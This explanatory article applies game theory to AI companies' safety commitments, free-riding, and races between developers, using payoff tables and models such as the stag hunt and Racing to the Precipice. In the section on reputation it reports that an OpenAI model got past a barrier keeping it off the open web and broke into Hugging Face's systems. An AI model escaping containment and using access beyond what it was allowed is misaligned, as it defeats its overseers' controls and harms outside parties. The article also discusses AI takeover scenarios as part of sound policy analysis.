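# Free-riding on AI safety commitments: why firms sign and whether they comply

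## What are AI safety commitments, and how can a firm free-ride on them?

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company to do, or not do, certain things for the sake of safety. A company may promise to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, to let outsiders examine them, or to halt training when a test goes badly. The leading developers have made many such promises since 2023, some alone and some jointly. Keeping them takes money and time. Much of the benefit, such as fewer accidents and more public trust in AI, reaches every company in the industry, including those that promised nothing. A company free-rides when it benefits from other companies' efforts without contributing its share.

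OpenAI took on a cost of this sort on 9 November 2026, when it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration by governments and AI companies that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had convened. The text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the developers that signed to disclosing what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to building mechanisms to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". Engineers have to build and maintain these mechanisms, and each use interrupts work that the company wants done. Google and Meta, which compete with OpenAI for customers and staff, did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. If OpenAI's mechanism one day stopped an accident that would have turned the public against AI, Google and Meta would benefit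 too, without having borne any of this cost.

It is harder to say whether they are in fact free-riding, because a signature alone does not show which firms are giving something up for safety. Google can build shutdown mechanisms without signing anything. OpenAI may have given up very little by signing, since developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

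### Kinds of commitment

Companies make some commitments alone, usually in a published safety framework. The framework states which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them, such as tightening security or delaying a release. The company writes the framework and can rewrite it. OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its charter, to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) before OpenAI did. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, observes that the charter doesn't define such a project or "close". The charter gives only a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

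Other commitments are joint pledges to governments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as testing and cybersecurity. Eight more companies joined in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). In May 2024, an international group of developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The central promise was that each developer would publish its own safety framework.

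OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers AI in general, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for the technology, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories endorsed internal controls on models, a dedicated team to run the controls, an outside auditor to check them and a board committee to oversee the team. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

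Companies have also set up their own bodies, the best known of which is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund it through fees and a board of their representatives oversees it. Under the entry conditions in the Forum's *Membership*, a company must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risk, give evidence that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum's safety work financially for at least three years. The Forum can see whether a member has paid its fee, but it is much harder to tell whether that member's reviews would hold back a product the company was counting on.

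### Ten firms and one safety effort

Economists call a benefit a public good when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is an example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that AI safety is also a public good. A company pays for its safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits, so the market tends to supply too little safety. This can happen even when every firm would like more.

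Suppose each of ten firms can make one safety effort, such as an extra month of testing before a release. A firm that makes the effort loses 1 unit, and every firm, including that one, gains 0.3 units. In game theory, the firms are players, and each player's net gain or loss is its payoff.

A firm that acts alone gives up 1 and gets back 0.3, so it loses 0.7. If all ten firms act, each gives up 1 and gets back 3 (ten times 0.3), for a net gain of 2. Every firm prefers that to nobody acting, which leaves each with a payoff of 0.

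Suppose *m* of the other nine firms make the effort. A firm gets 0.3(*m* + 1) − 1 if it acts and 0.3*m* if it doesn't. Acting leaves it 0.7 worse off whatever *m* is, so the firm does better by not acting even if all nine others act. Not acting is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Since all ten firms have the same dominant strategy, nobody acts. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, although all ten would be better off if they all acted.

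| Firms that act | Payoff to each firm that acts | Payoff to each firm that does not | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 10 | 2 | – | 20 |

If all ten firms are acting and one stops, its payoff rises from 2 to 2.7. The other nine lose 0.3 each, or 2.7 together, which is nearly four times the 0.7 that the firm gains. If only four firms act, each still comes out slightly ahead, with a payoff of 0.2, even though the other six contribute nothing. But any one of the four could raise its payoff to 0.9 by stopping.

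Free-riding is a problem when each firm's own return on a unit of effort, 0.3 in this example, is between 0.1 and 1. Above 1, every firm would make the effort for its own benefit and no agreement would be needed. Below 0.1, even the ten firms together would get back less than was put in. Firms also differ in size, and a very large one might gain enough from a safer industry to make the effort even if the others did not. Blomquist and colleagues call such actors a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. They are writing about powerful states, but the same reasoning would apply to a dominant AI company.

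The example makes two assumptions that favor the industry. It assumes the ten firms are not racing, so a firm that skips the effort saves 1 but does not also overtake a rival and take its customers. The table also counts only the firms' own gains. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, as saying after the White House meeting that the American public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions by AI developers. To the extent that Pascal is right, the shortfall in safety is larger than the firms' payoffs suggest.

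### Outside, inside and complying, inside and not complying

Suppose the ten firms draw up an agreement to make the effort. Each firm can stay out and do nothing, sign and comply (that is, do what the agreement says), or sign without complying.

If the other nine firms comply, the firm gets 2.7 by staying outside. If it joins, it also gets *r*, the value of the goodwill that signing earns from customers and officials, for a total of 2 + *r* if it complies and 2.7 + *r* if it doesn't. The outsider and the non-complying member are both free-riding, since both benefit from the other nine firms' efforts and contribute none.

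The two problems need different remedies. To bring in an outsider, the others have to make joining more attractive or staying out less attractive, for instance by sharing useful information only with members or by persuading governments to buy only from them. These measures don't affect a member that doesn't comply, because it already has all the benefits of membership. Somebody has to check what that member does and impose a loss of more than 0.7 if it doesn't comply. Mixing up the two problems can make matters worse. Public praise for every signatory raises *r*, and once *r* is positive, an outsider gains by signing. But complying would still leave the new member 0.7 worse off, so the list of signatories grows with no increase in safety.

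Real companies seldom fit the same position for every commitment. Google stayed out of the Paris Call but signed the White House Accord and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies' public behaviour against the 2023 pledges and found wide differences among signatories, with OpenAI highest at 83%.

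A company can also comply without changing anything. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies behind the White House Accord had already adopted several of its practices before they signed. A company that promises to continue what it already does complies from the first day and adds no safety. This is symbolic membership: joining an agreement or body without changing the behaviour that the agreement targets. The term covers companies that break their promises and companies whose promises required nothing new. A record of perfect compliance is therefore weak evidence of effort unless we know what the company was doing before.

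### What the free-rider takes

A firm can free-ride on a rival's restraint. When one developer delays a powerful model to test it, the risk of a serious accident falls for everybody, and competitors get time to catch up. Felstead quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and warned that even if one laboratory wants to act responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up". A competitor that uses the delay to advance brings back some of the risk that the delay removed and puts the firm that delayed at a disadvantage.

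Free-riding on a rival's safety research does less harm. If Anthropic publishes a better way to detect deception in a model and a competitor copies it, Anthropic still has the method and the competitor's models become safer. The harm comes later and is harder to see, because a company that expects others to copy its results has less reason to fund more research. Firms can limit this by sharing only within a group, which makes the knowledge what economists call a club good, available only to members. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement of this type in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. A member can still free-ride by using what others share and reporting nothing of its own.

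A firm can also free-ride on the industry's reputation. Customers and legislators often cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, so they judge developers together. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after getting past a barrier that should have kept it off the open web. Duball traces the latest push for AI safety to that breach, and when the push reached the White House in September, the heads of OpenAI's competitors took part too. Trump praised all the developers for their "tremendous self-policing." Reputation differs from a stable climate or a published method because a single firm can use it up. It is more like a stock of fish in the open sea, which Blomquist and colleagues class as a common good because everyone has access and what one party takes is gone for the others. A careless firm benefits from trust that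 careful firms built, and may leave them with less of it than they started with.

### Why speed and safety compete

Safety work mostly uses a company's scarcest resources, which are skilled researchers, computing power and time. The researchers who can work out why a model misbehaves could often be making the next model stronger instead. Safety tests run on the same chips that the company uses to train new models and serve paying customers. Time is the hardest of the three to replace, because a rival may release first during a month of pre-release testing.

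Felstead recalls that Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend), resigned in May 2024, complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". This is one person's account of a company he had just left, but a later report is consistent with it. According to company emails that *The New York Times* obtained and Duball summarises, OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing in the months before the Hugging Face breach, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks.

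Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, took the opposite view at the White House: "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". This is too strong as a general claim, but it holds for much safety work. A model that follows instructions reliably and does not delete a customer's files is both safer and easier to sell. Safety researchers also helped develop training on human ratings of a model's answers, which is part of what made chatbots useful to the public. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap "safety-capability entanglement", meaning that some safety measures make AI more capable and others need advanced AI to work at all.

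In the ten-firm example, entanglement adds a private return to the firm's effort. If the effort also improves the firm's own product by 0.5, the loss from acting alone shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2, and the firm still does not act. If the improvement is worth 0.8, the firm gains 0.1 by acting, and acting becomes the dominant strategy. Companies will therefore do some safety work even without an agreement, so large safety budgets do not prove that free-riding is absent. Free-riding is most likely on work that customers would not pay for, such as delaying a release or searching for dangers that users would never notice.

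Entanglement also discourages firms from sharing safety research. A firm that shares a safety method with its rivals may also be improving their products, so it has a reason to keep the method private even when sharing it would make every firm safer.

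## Is the choice between speed and safety a prisoner's dilemma?

In the ten-firm example, every firm did best by skipping the safety effort. The example left out racing and the chance that the strongest system causes a disaster, which would hurt its builder along with everyone else. With both included, a firm can do best by pausing if its rival pauses too.

Supporters of a race tend to doubt that such a pause could last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an agreement to limit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) looked "extremely unstable", because each side would be tempted to break it and afraid that the other would. A philosophy teacher quoted him and replied in an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, titled *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Aschenbrenner was writing about the United States and China, and most of the formal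 models also concern states. The same reasoning applies to firms, but a firm stands to win less than a state and would bear a smaller share of a disaster.

### Four payoffs, four games

Take two firms that each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or to pause. Each firm has four possible payoffs, which game theorists label with letters:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a firm gets by racing while its rival pauses.
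- *R*, the reward, is what each gets if both pause.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets if both race.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what a firm gets by pausing while its rival races.

The order of the four determines the game.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
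| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Pause | Race | Both pause, or both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both firms race although both would prefer that neither did. A stag hunt differs only in that *R*, the payoff when both hold back, is larger than *T*, the payoff for racing while the other holds back. It is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone, so waiting for the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter waits too. In a deadlock, both firms race and prefer this to both holding back. Each round of the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock if the risk that builds up over the rounds is left out. In harmony, each firm does better by holding back whatever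 the other does, so no agreement is needed.

### How likely does a disaster have to be?

In the model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gets *W* and the other gets *L*, which is negative. With probability *p* the builder loses control, and then both sides get *D*, a large loss. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the first system counts, because it can defeat or prevent any later one. The payoffs are therefore:

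- *T* = (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*
- *R* = 0
- *P* = (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *pD*
- *S* = (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD*

*P* is larger than *S*, because an even chance of winning beats certain defeat and the risk of disaster is the same either way. A firm that expects its rival to race should therefore race too. If the rival is going to pause, the firm compares *T* with *R*. The two are equal when (1 − *p*)*W* = *p*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the disaster loss. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

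*p*\* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold, where a firm does better by racing than by pausing even if its rival pauses, and a stag hunt above it. At very low *p*, the game can instead be a deadlock if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing.

If *W* = 1, *L* = −1 and *D* = −9, a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the threshold is 1/10.

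| Payoff | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| T (race alone) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| R (both pause) | 0 | 0 |
| P (both race) | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| S (pause alone) | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

At *p* = 0.20, a firm wants to pause if its rival will, but it can't be sure of that. Let *q* be the firm's estimate of the chance that its rival pauses. The firm's expected payoff is −2.6(1 − *q*) from pausing and −1.0*q* − 1.8(1 − *q*) from racing, so pausing is better only if *q* is at least 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The required *q* is higher when disaster is less likely. It is 0.63 at *p* = 0.15 and close to 1 just above the threshold. Firms can therefore find it almost as hard to stop racing in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma.

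The post was also a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued earlier in 2026 that a pause cannot hold unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, the threshold is 50% only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Anthropic head Dario Amodei and xAI founder Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Their estimates don't settle which game they are playing, since nobody knows how they weigh disaster against winning. One reader of the post objected that superintelligence could let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Somebody who believes that may set *W* very high.

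Ash's other worry was that a rival might build superintelligence in secret, succeed, and leave everyone else helpless. This concerns *L*, which does not appear in the threshold, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in this model. It can still make firms race, because a larger loss increases the trust a firm needs. If the loss is 3 rather than 1, the required confidence at *p* = 0.20 rises from 0.44 to 0.62.

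### A race that somebody must win

AI companies have mostly promised to test and take precautions as they build stronger systems, not to stop building them. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, analyses a choice closer to this one. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Artificial general intelligence arrives in either case. The country that gets it first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

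A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The condition for a prisoner's dilemma is that this gain exceeds the shared cost:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the shared cost *c* exceeds the gain from accelerating alone, the countries face what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the payoffs in stag-hunt order. For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 2, so a shared cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 4 gives a stag hunt. Despite its title, the study does not find that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma.

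The RAND condition separates the size of the prize from how much speed improves a player's odds of winning it. If cutting a month of tests barely changes a firm's chance of being first, so that *x* is 0.45, the gain in this example shrinks from 2 to 0.4. A firm might then keep the tests even if the prize is enormous. Firms can most easily agree on precautions that hardly slow them down.

The assumption that exactly one country wins is harder to accept for companies, which release competing systems side by side. It also leaves out the risk added by a second reckless developer, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. In the earlier example with *p* = 0.20, suppose that both firms finish their systems and that each system carries an independent 20% risk. If both race, the chance of disaster is then 36%, and *P* falls from −1.80 to −3.24. That is worse than the −2.60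 a firm gets by pausing alone, so the firm now does better by pausing even if its rival races. This makes it a harmony game. Few people describe the AI race this way, but the result follows if a second racer adds enough risk of its own.

### The case for a "trust dilemma"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two beliefs held by people who want a race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But they argue that a state facing permanent inferiority would have reason to attack its rival's project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control. And whoever controlled it could overpower the institutions of their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint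 even to winning, and that they face a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the two players' payoffs in the reverse of the usual order. Read in the usual order, the table would show a harmony game, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They can therefore say that verification could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement.

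Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States puts the risk of losing control of its own system at 10%. It sees a 20% chance that China will build a system if it does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds. On these figures it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The examples differ because a safe American win is no worse than mutual restraint in this one, while in the table restraint is worth five times as much as winning. The claim that weak verification is enough therefore depends heavily on how much the decision-makers value winning.

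In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by revising its payoffs. They start with the game that supporters of racing have in mind, where *T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0. They cut *P* from 2 to 1 because, they argue, a race leaves less time for safety research and legislation and makes several separate catastrophes more likely, including an AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and preventive war. They cut *T* from 4 to 3 because they question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. They raise *R* from 3 to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint work on safety techniques and less military tension. The resulting payoffs, *R* = 5, *T* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, make the game a stag hunt.

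The first of these steps does not end the dilemma. A lower *P* makes a joint race worse, but a firm whose rival pauses compares *T* with *R*. The dangers of racing give that firm a reason to pause only if they also reduce what it gets by racing alone. They surely do, since a lone racer can also lose control of its system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not lower *T* to reflect this, so they probably understate their case here. The increase in *R* is more questionable for firms. Two companies that merely stopped would not gain from joint research, so those gains belong to a more ambitious agreement than a pause.

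Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts that the winner would take all apply especially to firms. They argue that military dominance may require a very long lead, because a competitor only slightly behind could still defend itself. Leads are hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or train their own on its answers. Researchers also move between the leading laboratories and take knowledge with them. If winning is worth half as much in the LessWrong example, the threshold falls from 10% to about 5%, and more firms are in a stag hunt. AI that speeds up AI research could have the opposite effect by letting a small lead grow quickly. They consider this possibility and call their arguments inconclusive.

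### If the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse disaster would not make firms more careful. He compares deploying a system first with coming second. If the system is safe, the leader takes nearly the whole prize and the follower gets almost nothing, but if it is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster. The disaster therefore cancels out when a firm compares the two payoffs, leaving only the prize and the cost of the investment. A firm may deploy even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse, because the expected loss from deploying rises while the incentive to go first stays the same.

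The cancellation also appears in the LessWrong example. At *p* = 0.20, a firm whose rival is racing gets −1.80 by racing and −2.60 by pausing, so racing is 0.80 better. With a disaster ten times as bad, the payoffs are −18.0 and −18.8, and racing is still 0.80 better. But the worse disaster means a firm should pause if it sees even a 5% chance that its rival will pause, where before it needed a 44% chance.

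Tan and the RAND study therefore disagree about whether the rival might hold back. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race under way, in which each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. If that is right, the size of the disaster is irrelevant to the choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no opponent is certain to race, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. They take no position on whether to race against an opponent that is certain to. Tan's premise looks too strong for AI companies if it means that no rival would ever slow down, but a company that has watched its competitors release one model after another may reasonably think a slowdown unlikely.

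The cancellation also requires the disaster to hit everyone equally. An AI disaster short of extinction would fall mostly on the public, and a company can lose no more than it is worth. A 2023 essay in Time made a similar point about the prize, that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors may care a great deal. Suppose a disaster costs society 9 but the firm only 4. The firm's threshold then rises from 10% to 20%. At a risk of 15%, the firm is in a prisoner's dilemma, though it would be in a stag hunt if it bore the full cost.

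### Can a firm see that its rival has paused?

A firm in a stag hunt needs evidence that its rival has paused. Katzke and Futerman think states could get this evidence, because a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centers that satellites can observe. They concede that the monitoring needed to prove compliance also exposes military secrets, a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found often causes arms control to fail. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to rule out arms control for AI in general, since its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable, but not for superintelligence.

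Most company commitments look more like the hard case, where checking compliance can expose secrets. Satellite images can show a data center but not whether the chips inside are running safety tests or training the next model. An auditor could find out but might also learn the company's product plans, which gives firms the same reason armies have to keep inspectors out.

Observation can help even in a prisoner's dilemma if it comes early enough. At *p* = 0.05, racing alone is worth 0.50 to a firm, but if the rival notices and starts racing too, the firm gets −0.45. A firm can then expect to lose by breaking a pause if it thinks there is more than a 53% chance that its rival will notice in time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about building verification into AI chips, makes a similar calculation. If an agreement is worth 1, a win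 1.5, and a loss or disaster 0, and the risk of disaster is 10%, a player gains by breaking the agreement only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. Models in which firms choose repeatedly, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), extend this idea.

### Changing the payoffs or giving assurance

In a stag hunt, a policy has to give each firm good reason to expect that the others will pause. Inspections and shared data on computer use can do this without fines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which provides information about what others are doing, from enforcement, which changes what a firm gets by defecting.

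Information alone won't make firms pause in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 0.05, a firm that is certain its rival will pause still gains 0.50 by racing, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty between 0.50 and 0.95 on any firm that races would remove that gain and turn the game into a stag hunt. Each firm would still need assurance that its rival will pause, because a firm facing a racing rival would do better to race and pay the penalty. With no way to check who is complying, every firm could therefore end up racing and paying. It would take a penalty above 0.95 to make pausing the best choice whatever the rival did.

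Measures other than penalties can change payoffs. Tan proposes making a developer liable for the harm its system causes. The follower does not share this cost, so it does not cancel. He also proposes sharing the prize, so that coming second is less of a loss. Even without new policy, payoffs can change if the players come to see the risk differently. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. Adding new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse, but adding existential risk that accumulates over time can create conditions for cooperation.

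### Firms that disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both players see the same risks and rewards, but AI companies don't. Suppose one firm puts *p* at 0.05 and another puts it at 0.20, and they agree on everything else. The optimistic firm is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever the other firm does. The worried firm is in a stag hunt and would pause if the other firm did. But if it knows what the optimist believes, it also knows that the optimist will race, so it races too and gets −1.80 instead of the −2.60 it would get by pausing alone. Inspecting the optimist would only confirm that it is racing. A penalty above 0.50 on racing would help, as would evidence that raised the optimist's estimate above 0.10, so research on the size of the risk has strategic value. In either case, the worried firm would still have to learn that the optimist's incentives had changed.

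Firms may also disagree about whose system is dangerous. Suppose each thinks its own system carries a 5% risk and its rival's carries 20%. The average, 12.5%, is above the threshold, so the firms would be in a stag hunt if both accepted that figure for both systems. But each firm uses the 5% figure when it considers a race that it wins. Racing alone is then worth 0.50 to each firm, so both are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Tan calls the extra incentive to win the race the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to race if they also trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

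Even firms that agree about every risk can have different incentives if one is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between a leading and a lagging state, in which the winner causes a disaster 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused. In one winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty about the technology, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then does best by pausing whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard does best by racing whatever the leader does. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". A market leader could therefore sign a pledge to slow down and mean it, while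 a firm in second place would have to give up its best chance of catching up to keep the same pledge.

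## How does competition lower the safety that firms choose?

In the games so far, a firm could either race or pause. A firm that races must also decide how carefully to do it, for example how many weeks to spend on testing while a rival prepares its own release. In most models of this choice, a firm takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals or when its rivals are close behind. The results vary more on whether extra money or better information reduces safety.

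### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The race has three steps:

1. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*.
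2. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
3. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's own level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 80%, compared with 40% if the more careful team had won.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between firms, enmity can measure how much a firm loses when a competitor succeeds first, even if there is no dislike between them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms in this way and defines capability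 as the speed at which a firm could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation, since developers know their own resources but not how hard the problem is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, as opposed to letting a rival win, is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and a rival's success would cost the team *e*. The cut also has a price. The team's AI is now more dangerous by *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and it wins with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price:

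*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The number of teams affects the result only by changing how much harm a team expects from cutting its own safety. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own recklessness, but cutting safety improves its odds of winning by as much as it would with fewer rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

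| Maximum capability *µ* | Enmity *e* | Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

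In every pair of rows, going from two teams to five raises the risk, and halving the enmity never raises it. A larger *µ* lowers the risk because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The percentages have no empirical meaning because nobody can measure *µ* for AI companies.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

More surprisingly, teams with no information are never less safe than the others in the table, and they are often much safer.

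When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without losing its lead. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses safety of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows safety of 0.6.

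Close races are therefore more dangerous, and adding teams makes a race closer. With *n* teams, the average gap between the top two is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so it falls from a third of *µ* with two teams to a sixth with five.

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak and small ones if it is strong. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but in this case it can lower the risk when *µ* is large. A disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak, and each added team makes that less probable. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. But if all capabilities are known, the same change raises it from about 10% to 22%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that splitting up teams would help only in very specific situations, and that encouraging them to merge was usually better.

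The result on information concerns how strong a rival's model is, whereas the inspections that help firms out of a stag hunt check whether the rival has run its safety tests. A firm has a reason to run its own tests if an inspector confirms that a rival has done so, but a reason to skip them if it learns that the rival's model is nearly as strong. An audit could report on the tests while keeping the model's abilities confidential, although in practice a test for dangerous abilities reveals something about both.

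The model also leaves out several things that matter to firms. A team chooses its safety level once and cannot react later or drop out. It has no budget, and safety work never improves its product.

### One budget for speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of what they call doom. They found that when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives earlier and its arrival is more likely to end in doom. In an account of the work by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda noted that this goes against the usual assumption that more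 competition produces better outcomes.

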